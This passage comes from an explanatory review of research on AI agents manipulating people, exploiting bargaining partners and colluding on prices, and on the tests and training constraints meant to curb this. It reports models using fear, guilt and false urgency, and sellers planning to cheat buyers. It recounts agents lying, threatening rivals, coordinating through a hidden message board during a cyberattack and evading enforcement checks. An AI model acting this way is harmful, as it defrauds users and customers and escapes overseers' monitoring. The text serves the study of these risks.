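The study separates propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate, from efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do. To measure propensity, the study used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an "other" group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of those without it.

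Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but this made almost no difference to the outcome. In the policy experiments, explicit steering led to slightly more belief changes and petition signatures, though none of the differences was significant. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini attacked an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information, and less likely to in those where it appealed to fear or guilt.

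These correlations don't show that guilt fails as a tactic, because Gemini may have used guilt mostly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

The researchers counted cues only in policy, so the result on frequency is clearest there. Across finance and health, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on three of the eight outcomes, all of them changes of belief. Instructions to manipulate therefore help in some settings, though it is unknown whether they worked by increasing these eight cues. In policy, the cues may have added little because the arguments already accounted for most of the persuasion. That would fit the large British study described earlier, in which supplying facts and evidence was among the most effective ways to persuade.

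The cue counts are rough. The language model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about these difficult cases, so the problem lies partly in the definitions. Tests with simulated users can also be misleading. When a language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and 22.3% without, at least twice the rates with real people. In simulated conversations where Gemini only had to help the user decide, the figure was 1.9%.

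A developer who counted only cues would therefore overestimate how much explicit steering changed people's views on policy, while one who measured only changes in belief couldn't tell whether evidence or pressure had caused them. Neither measure shows whether people ended up worse off, because the supplements were invented and the question about facial recognition had no right answer. The experiments also didn't vary what Gemini knew about each person, so they can't show how much it gained from working out what people thought.

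### Tests among agents

Researchers set the payoffs in games between AI agents, so they can measure exactly what each side loses, but many tests report only whether the agents completed the task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a high success rate in a mixed-motive game can hide exploitation. It describes one test suite, LLM-Deliberation, in which six agents negotiate over five issues and an agent may be cooperative, greedy or a saboteur. It also cautions that results from such stylised games may not carry over to real use, because agents' behaviour depends heavily on context.

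The partners an agent faces in a test matter as much as the game. Two copies of a model may cooperate only because they tend to make the same choice, so a test needs unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) and *M3-BENCH* (2026) both evaluate language-model agents in mixed-motive settings, and the second examines the agents' behavior as well as the results. An older suite, Melting Pot, places trained agents among background players they have never met. Its main score is the average reward of the trained agents alone, so an agent could raise its score by exploiting the background players.

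Pairing an agent with weaker or more trusting partners is the best test of its restraint, because it could exploit them. In the Trust-and-Split experiments described earlier, Advantage Alignment agents did equally well with each other but took more than their share from partners who always cooperated. Testing each agent only with copies of itself would not have revealed this.

*TERMS-Bench* varies the partner by drawing simulated counterparts from six families of behaviour, and every agent faces the same hidden types, price limits and random events. Each agent states its belief about the counterpart's type, so a researcher can tell a bad inference from a bad decision. One test puts the counterpart under more time pressure than the agent to show whether the agent exploits that pressure. Since the benchmark instructs the agent to maximise its own gain, exploiting a rushed counterpart counts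 as good performance.

A program sets the counterpart's prices, and GPT-5.2 only puts the program's decisions into words. This makes the comparisons fair but also means nobody can talk GPT-5.2 into a worse price. The benchmark is therefore better suited to measuring inference and bargaining than manipulation through language.

Other agents can find weaknesses in a market without being told to look for them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online marketplace where buyers could judge sellers only by their reputations. Questions about the sellers' thinking revealed an intention to abandon a bad reputation and return under a new identity 63% of the time, and an intention to exploit the early rounds, before buyers' feedback had built up, 43% of the time. The sellers' actions showed a similar pattern, though an intention to cheat is not the same as a measured loss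 to buyers.

Some of the people harmed may not be players. In the four-firm pricing game described earlier, raising every price from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the firms' total profit by about 0.48 per period. Customers lose about 0.66 in consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. A test that scored only the four agents would count the extra 0.48 as successful cooperation. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that reading agents' written reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion, so a test has to measure outcomes too.

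### A paired test

A more direct test would compare the same agent with and without a model of its partner, in some games where their interests agree and others where they conflict. The design below is an illustration, not an existing benchmark, though some experiments come close to it. It reports two numbers for each game:

joint gain = (both players' total payoff with the model) − (their total payoff without it)

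partner's change = (partner's payoff with the model) − (partner's payoff without it)

Suppose a rice seller's agent that can't estimate the buyer's limit makes a deal 80% of the time, at $1.50. Each side then gains $0.40 on average. With the estimate, the agent always makes a deal, but at $1.70, so the seller gains $0.70 and the buyer $0.30. The estimate raises their combined gain by $0.20 but lowers the buyer's by $0.10. Both numbers are needed to see that it made trade more efficient and left the buyer worse off.

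The ShapeLLM experiments described earlier allow a similar calculation. For each game, the table compares the result when a shaper plays with the result when two naive learners play.

| Game | Joint gain | Opponent's change |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | +5.32 | +2.66 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | +6.74 | +1.86 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2.06 | −0.90 |
| Chicken | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | −1.02 |

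In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff doubled while the opponent lost almost everything. A benchmark that ranked agents by total payoff would have given the shaper a higher score for this result. The shaper differed from a naive learner in its training as well as in its information about the opponent, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a partner model.

The car-sale negotiations by Cosentino and colleagues come closer to telling the two uses apart, because only the information changed. When the seller alone received the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained more than the seller lost, and the joint score rose by 0.025. When both sides were informed, the joint score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. By these two measures, the effect of the information was mildly cooperative and not exploitative. But all the negotiations involved the same kind of sale, and the sellers' failure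 to profit may reflect a lack of skill more than restraint.

Cosentino and colleagues also measured how agents used their beliefs from one offer to the next. They recorded how far each offer moved towards what the agent thought its partner wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own priorities. A seller that offers faster delivery for a higher price scores on both measures, while one that offers it and asks for nothing in return scores only on the first. These measures could help show whether an agent that leaves its partner better off is trading well or just giving in.

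A language model can still infer a good deal about its partner from the conversation after the partner model is removed, so the test compares an agent that knows more about the partner with one that knows less. Some runs should also describe the wrong partner in equal detail, to check that any gains come from understanding the partner and not just from a longer prompt.

Varying the agent's partner model shows what inference adds. To see what the agent does with that inference, testers would keep the model and change the agent's objective, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their two trustees. They would also need many games, since the car-sale results were uncertain even with 100 negotiations in each condition.

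### Official thresholds for manipulation

Developers and regulators have set thresholds for manipulation but define it differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, roughly the comparison that the information cards provide. The framework gives no figure for "substantially", so it is unclear what odds ratio would cross the threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory and places it under misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model.

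The Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a much lower threshold. It treats a significant shift in the opinion of a person or another model as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", especially if the influence is hidden or unfair. Most of the 18 models it assessed fell in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached the red zone, where development or release should stop. Because this measure combines persuasion with manipulation, a model that changes minds with good evidence could end up in the yellow zone.

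Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. It also notes that causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical. A test before release can therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether a model would cause the harm needed for the ban to apply.

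The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose models comply with other parts of the AI Act. It describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers to strategically distort their behaviour or beliefs. Georgetown University's research centre CSET lists this among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess, along with biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. But developers who sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

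The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, argues in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) that this category is too abstract to act on. It wants the code to name specific threats to elections, such as voter suppression. The signatories have also been discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

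These thresholds mostly concern large or serious harms from changing people's beliefs, so they are poorly suited to detecting exploitation in bargaining. Suppose a seller's agent infers the most each buyer will pay and charges $1.99 for rice instead of $1.50, without saying anything false. Across a million sales, buyers would pay an extra $490,000, even though no single buyer would suffer significant harm and the agent may not have changed anyone's opinion. The agent would probably stay below all four thresholds, but a paired test would detect the buyers' loss.

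## Which training constraints could keep the cooperative use?

If a paired test shows that an agent gains at its partner's expense, the developer could limit what the agent knows about people, change what it is rewarded for, or penalise some of its actions. Any of these can also reduce cooperation, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Avoiding models of people

The most direct remedy is to build AI systems that don't model people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant called for more research on this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their "human models" include models of what people want, what they approve of and how they think.

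One of their arguments concerns human review of an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs transit systems, and half of its designs are good. If reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what reviewers like, and they now approve 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of the approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could reverse a system's goal. If the system knew what people wanted, it would then aim for what they least wanted. A similar bug in a system that only solved puzzles would probably do less harm. They add that a system with an accurate model of people would need little change to manipulate them. The two trustees that Dezfouli and colleagues trained support this, since they used the same model of human investors and differed only in their reward.

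The main drawback of an assistant with no model of its user is that it's less useful, because it can't work out what a vague request means. Someone would have to specify every task precisely, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this. They also concede that human models are hard to keep out, because even a puzzle contains information about the people who designed it.

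One suggestion is that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which learn from human text, so this option remains realistic mainly for narrow systems such as theorem provers. It also wouldn't prevent all exploitation, since the bandit algorithms described earlier kept prices high with no information that a rival existed.

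Withholding particular facts is less drastic. A seller's agent can understand how people bargain without knowing this buyer's budget. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. But the same facts can help both sides. In the rice example, the seller's assistant can't propose an even split of the surplus unless it knows the buyer's limit.

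### Developing protective abilities first

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that make people safer and, where possible, delaying those that add risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course gives the example of cars, where the number of road deaths depends partly on how soon seat belts follow fast cars. According to the course, nobody has a clear answer about how to apply this to cooperative AI, because it is hard to design protection against harms that haven't happened yet. In practice, researchers in the field consider the risks when they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and the course advises them to consult safety-minded colleagues because publication is hard to undo.

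The ℵ-IPOMDP alarm is a plausible candidate for early development, and a better one than ToM-SB training. The alarm helps a shallow reasoner resist a deeper one without teaching the shallow reasoner to deceive, whereas ToM-SB training protects a secret by making the model better at deception.

Training meant to protect a model can have harmful side effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left them out when training Claude Opus 4.8. If it removed both at once, the comparison can't show which was responsible.

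The ability to punish others is just as hard to classify because, according to the course, both social norms and extortion depend on it.

### Rewarding agents for other people's gains

A developer can leave the agent's knowledge alone and change its reward. The simplest way is to add a share of the other player's payoff:

U = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

In the earlier game, a player can give up 1 to give the other 3. An agent with this reward gives whenever 3w is greater than 1. A pure altruist (w = 1) always gives, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat gives in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows what a partner earns per round in the long run.

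| Partner's behaviour | Against a pure altruist | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 2 | 2 |
| Never gives | 3 | 0 |

A selfish partner that learns by trial and error will learn to exploit the altruist and to cooperate with tit-for-tat, if it values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. Tit-for-tat loses only 1 in total to a partner that never gives, while the altruist loses 1 in every round. In Trust-and-Split, the language models trained on the sum of both rewards had the same weakness as the altruist.

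Reciprocal training avoids this by letting the weight depend on the partner. For the Bayesian Reciprocator, w is the probability that the partner is a Reciprocator too. Advantage Alignment bases the weight on how well recent rounds have gone for the agent. In simplified form, it scores an action as

own advantage + β × S × other player's advantage

An action's advantage for a player is how much better it turns out than that player's average. S is the sum of the agent's own recent advantages, and β is a constant. Suppose we treat the agent's loss of 1 and the other player's gain of 3 as their advantages from the act of giving, and set β to 0.1. When S is 5, β × S is 0.5, so the act scores −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and training encourages it. When S is −5, the act scores −1 − 0.5 × 3 = −2.5 and training discourages it.

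Reciprocity requires a record of results but no theory of mind. Inference can still help, as when the Bayesian Reciprocator infers whether a refusal was selfish or a reasonable response to an earlier refusal. Reciprocity protects the agent better than it protects the agent's partners, since the Advantage Alignment agents still exploited players who always cooperated.

The choice of training partners can matter as much as the reward. Mixing random strategies into training led Weis and colleagues' small sequence models to cooperate, but it is still unclear whether varied partners would do the same for large language models.

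Asking a model to be fair takes much less work than training it to be. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, instructed six models to be greedy, fair or selfless in 2,700 ultimatum games. The models nearly always chose strategies that suited their instructions, but the greedy and selfless ones were less extreme than the researchers expected such people to be. They expected a greedy proposer, for example, to ask for at least 70% of the money. They suspect that earlier training on human preferences made the models more moderate.

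They also prompted some agents to reason about the other player's beliefs and desires. Most of the apparent effects of the reasoning method disappeared once they accounted for similarities between games played under the same conditions, while the effects of the assigned disposition largely remained. But whoever deploys the agent can change the prompt that sets the disposition, so it offers little protection against a user who wants a greedy agent.

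Rewarding an agent for another player's gains can also hurt people outside the game. Take the two firms from the earlier example, each of which sells 12 − 2p + r units at price p when its rival charges r, with free production. If each firm maximises its own profit plus w times its rival's, both charge

p = 12 / (3 − w)

With w = 0, the price is 4, the competitive level. With w = 0.5 it is 4.80, and with w = 1 it is 6, the monopoly price. Customers therefore pay more as each firm's agent gives more weight to the other firm's profit. If the reward gave customers' gains the same weight as both firms' profits, the price would fall to the cost of production, but a seller would have little reason to train its agent that way. The course makes the related point that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion.

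Cooperative training may also make agents too willing to follow each other. Anderson describes an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. Many details are still unclear, and Anderson calls his conclusions somewhat speculative.

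Finally, the reward has to measure the behavior it is meant to encourage. In ToP-ToM, a robot given a bonus for its partner's trust mostly learned to avoid deception that the partner would discover.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

Some kinds of influence are hard to account for in a reward. For example, few people would want a company to decide which political views its news feed should reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a reward that gives the agent no reason to change such things. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their main examples are people's preferences and political beliefs.

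An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises its expected reward, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate state Z:

maximise E[R(a, Z under a)]

A path-specific objective replaces Z with the value it would have had under a default action, written ā:

maximise E[R(a, Z under ā)]

Suppose a recommender chooses a feed for two days and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The balanced feed is the default. The sensational feed gets fewer clicks at first, but it changes the user's tastes overnight.

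| Feed | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 2 | Day 2 if tastes were as under the default | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensational | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 8 |

An ordinary agent picks the sensational feed, but the path-specific agent picks the balanced one because it gets no credit for the five extra clicks that come from changing the user's tastes. It still needs a model of the user to predict the clicks, so this approach keeps the inference while removing one reason to misuse it.

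The agent may still change people as a side effect. If the user had clicked on the sensational feed six times on the first day, the feed's path-specific total would be 12, and the agent would choose it even though it changes the user's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them, but they consider proving it for any system an open problem.

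The objective is also hard to calculate. Experiments can't measure the required quantity for effects more than one step ahead, because no user can both see the sensational feed and have the later tastes of someone who never saw it. The developer has to rely on a causal model of the user, which may be wrong.

In bargaining, the method would stop only some forms of exploitation. If the buyer's beliefs counted as delicate, the seller's agent would gain nothing by calling $1.95 a fair price for rice. The agent could still work out that the buyer will pay up to $2.00 and hold out for $1.99, because that doesn't require changing what the buyer believes. The method would also be useless for a tutor if the student's beliefs counted as delicate, since a tutor's job is to change them.

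### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, deal with side effects by measuring the change itself. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences.
2. They choose some "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be a problem.
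3. They measure how far the predicted preferences depart from the safe ones, and penalise the recommender for the difference.

The distance is

D = Σ E[x · u − x · u_safe]

In this formula, x describes the item the user picks, u is the user's preferences under the recommender, and u_safe is the user's preferences after a safe shift. Each product measures how much the user would engage with that item, and we sum the products over time. In the feed example, the balanced feed is the safe case. The sensational feed gets 13 clicks under the user's new tastes and would get 8 under the safe ones, so D is 5.

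Suppose the recommender maximises clicks − λD, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the sensational feed scores 8, the same as under the path-specific objective, and the balanced feed scores higher, at 10. With λ = 0.5, the sensational feed scores 10.5 and is chosen, so a weak penalty might not change the recommender's choice.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender with no incentive to change future preferences did the same to a lesser degree, which is evidence against relying on incentives alone. By the researchers' own measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender with the penalty.

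The penalised recommender scores well partly because it was trained to stay close to the safe shifts. A better test would be to ask real users later whether they were happy with how their tastes had changed. The method also requires a simulator of how people respond to influence, the kind Dezfouli and colleagues used to train their adversary. A company that builds one to protect its users could also use it to steer them.

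### Which influence is legitimate?

Both methods measure the agent's effect on people against a baseline, so the result depends on which baseline the developer picks. In the feed example, suppose the company already uses the sensational feed and makes it the baseline. The path-specific calculation then scores both feeds using the tastes that the sensational feed produces. The sensational feed scores 13, and the balanced feed, which now gets perhaps three clicks on the second day, scores 8. The agent therefore picks the sensational feed, which changes the user's tastes even though the agent has no incentive to change them.

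Carroll and colleagues consider two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, but measuring against these makes every change suspect, even though people's tastes change all the time. The other is the "natural" shift, which they estimate by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. But a random feed influences people too, and in their simulation it moved preferences towards the opposite end of the scale from the other recommenders.

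Neither baseline accounts for whether the user would welcome a change. Suppose someone comes to love chess through a recommended video. They had no interest in chess at first, and a random feed would rarely have shown them any, so both baselines would penalise the recommendation. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

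The baseline for a persuader could be silence, a neutral summary or what the listener would believe after hearing all the relevant facts. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking shifts a patient's beliefs a lot compared with silence, but hardly at all compared with the fully informed baseline. A selective argument of the kind that wins MindGames moves beliefs far from the informed baseline. That baseline best fits the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, but somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. The choice of baseline also affects tests, as the information cards in Google DeepMind's manipulation study showed.

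### Bans and penalties

When the harm comes from several agents acting together, a developer can forbid it in the prompt, or a market operator can punish it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two in a market where two firms each make two products. The firms choose quantities instead of prices, and a product's price falls as the total quantity Q rises:

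price = 100 − Q/2

The setup copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. In its main case, one firm makes product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. In the competitive equilibrium, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead practice what economists call market division, with each making only the product it can make more cheaply and limiting its output to 60, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

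Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some games paired two different models. Under the first set, nothing discouraged collusion. Under the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. Under the third, a program checked the firms' quantities every round and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

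The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average rating, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
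| Average rating, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average rating, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The ban had little effect on average and may even have increased collusion between GPT-5 Mini agents. Enforcement lowered the collusion rating in all six combinations of models. At least one warning or penalty was issued in 81 of the 90 games, so enforcement did not work by threat alone.

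According to the researchers' condition for deterrence, a selfish firm has no reason to collude if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its expected cost. Market division brings each firm about 356 more per round. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to cost at least 711. A fine of 35% of the firm's 1,800 profit is 630, slightly too little, while the 75% fine is 1,350.

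The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because the enforcement program also gave the firms much more specific instructions. Every round, the firms received a notice with their review status and advice to diversify across products. Some of the improvement may come from this advice.

The rating can also miss collusion. If each firm makes 27.5 units of each product, prices rise to 72.50, higher than under market division, and each firm earns about 1,512, more than in the competitive equilibrium. The rating would still be 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The enforcement program checks for quantities that stay too similar, but the firms could avoid this check by varying theirs a little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

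### Why one ban worked and another failed

Keppo and colleagues found that a prompt telling pricing agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, could stop it almost completely. For two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the prompt lowered the average price from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it.

GPT-5 Mini reacted badly to the ban in the other experiment, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. The difference between the games probably explains more of it. An agent that sets prices can avoid collusion simply by charging less. An agent that sets quantities for two products has no such simple rule, because even in a competitive market it makes sense for a firm to produce more of whatever it makes cheaply. The agent has to judge when this becomes market division.

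The wording of the ban in *Institutional AI* may have made this harder. It prohibited market division but also told each firm to choose the quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit". An agent that had learned from experience that specialising was profitable could follow that instruction and ignore the ban. The studies also measured different outcomes. Keppo and colleagues measured prices, while Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured specialisation and market share, which could stay high even if a ban made firms produce more. Profits were about 4% lower with the ban, so the ban may have had a small effect that the rating missed. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same wording in both games and measure prices in each.

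Keppo and colleagues ran only five games per condition, and their agents overreacted, charging about $1.04 for a product that cost $1.00 to make when the competitive price was about $1.47. No firm would want an agent that gives up nearly all its profit. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they did.

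A third experiment falls between these two. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, published in September, used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the pricing game designed by Fish and colleagues, with both versions of their instructions. Garra tried three remedies:

- a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market
- a penalty that grew as a firm kept overcharging, which the agents saw only as lower profit
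- a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level

The table shows an index based on prices, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Remedy | Instructions stressing profit | Instructions mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

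When the instructions stressed profit, the warning more than halved the index, but six of the seven games still ended above the competitive price. With the hidden penalty, three of the seven did. The agents knew nothing about the penalty, so this result supports the idea that incentives can reduce collusion without advice. Garra searched the agents' written plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

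With only seven games per condition and one model, the difference between the warning and the penalty could be due to chance. The penalty formula also uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate but a real regulator would have to estimate. The third seller lowered prices the most, partly because it took customers from the other two, so its effect combines ordinary competition with any disruption of collusion.

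Training could also include penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training models to maximise their profit after fines, hoping the models will learn to follow the rules, but the researchers haven't tested this. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding a language model to look for it may teach agents to hide it better. Williams and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a filter and their booking chatbot switched to subtler manipulation.
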